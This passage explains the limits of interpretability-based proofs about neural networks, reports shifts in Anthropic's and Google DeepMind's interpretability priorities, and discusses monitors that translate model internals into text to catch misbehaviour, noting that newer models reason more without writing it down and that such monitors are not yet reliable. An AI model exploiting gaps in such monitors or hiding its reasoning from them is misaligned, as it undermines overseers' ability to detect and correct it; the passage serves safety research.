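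They also identified a serious obstacle. An explanation of a trained network is never exact, and what it leaves out looks like unstructured noise. A compact proof has to assume that all these small errors add up in the worst direction. If 100 parts of a network are each off by 0.01 in random directions, the total error is typically about 0.1, but the proof must allow for a total of 1. In a large network, this allowance can easily exceed the quantity the proof is meant to bound, which makes the result vacuous.

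Full explanations of large models have proved hard to obtain. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted away from its long-standing goal of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. That goal had proved difficult, and the company needed results it could use within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

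Partial understanding has been more useful for monitoring than for proof. Lindsey reports progress on translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools. They matter more as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which Claude Mythos 5.2 does much better than earlier Claude models. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to use as a primary safeguard. A developer who relies on one has to measure how much misbehaviour it catches, and that measurement has the same limits as any other test.
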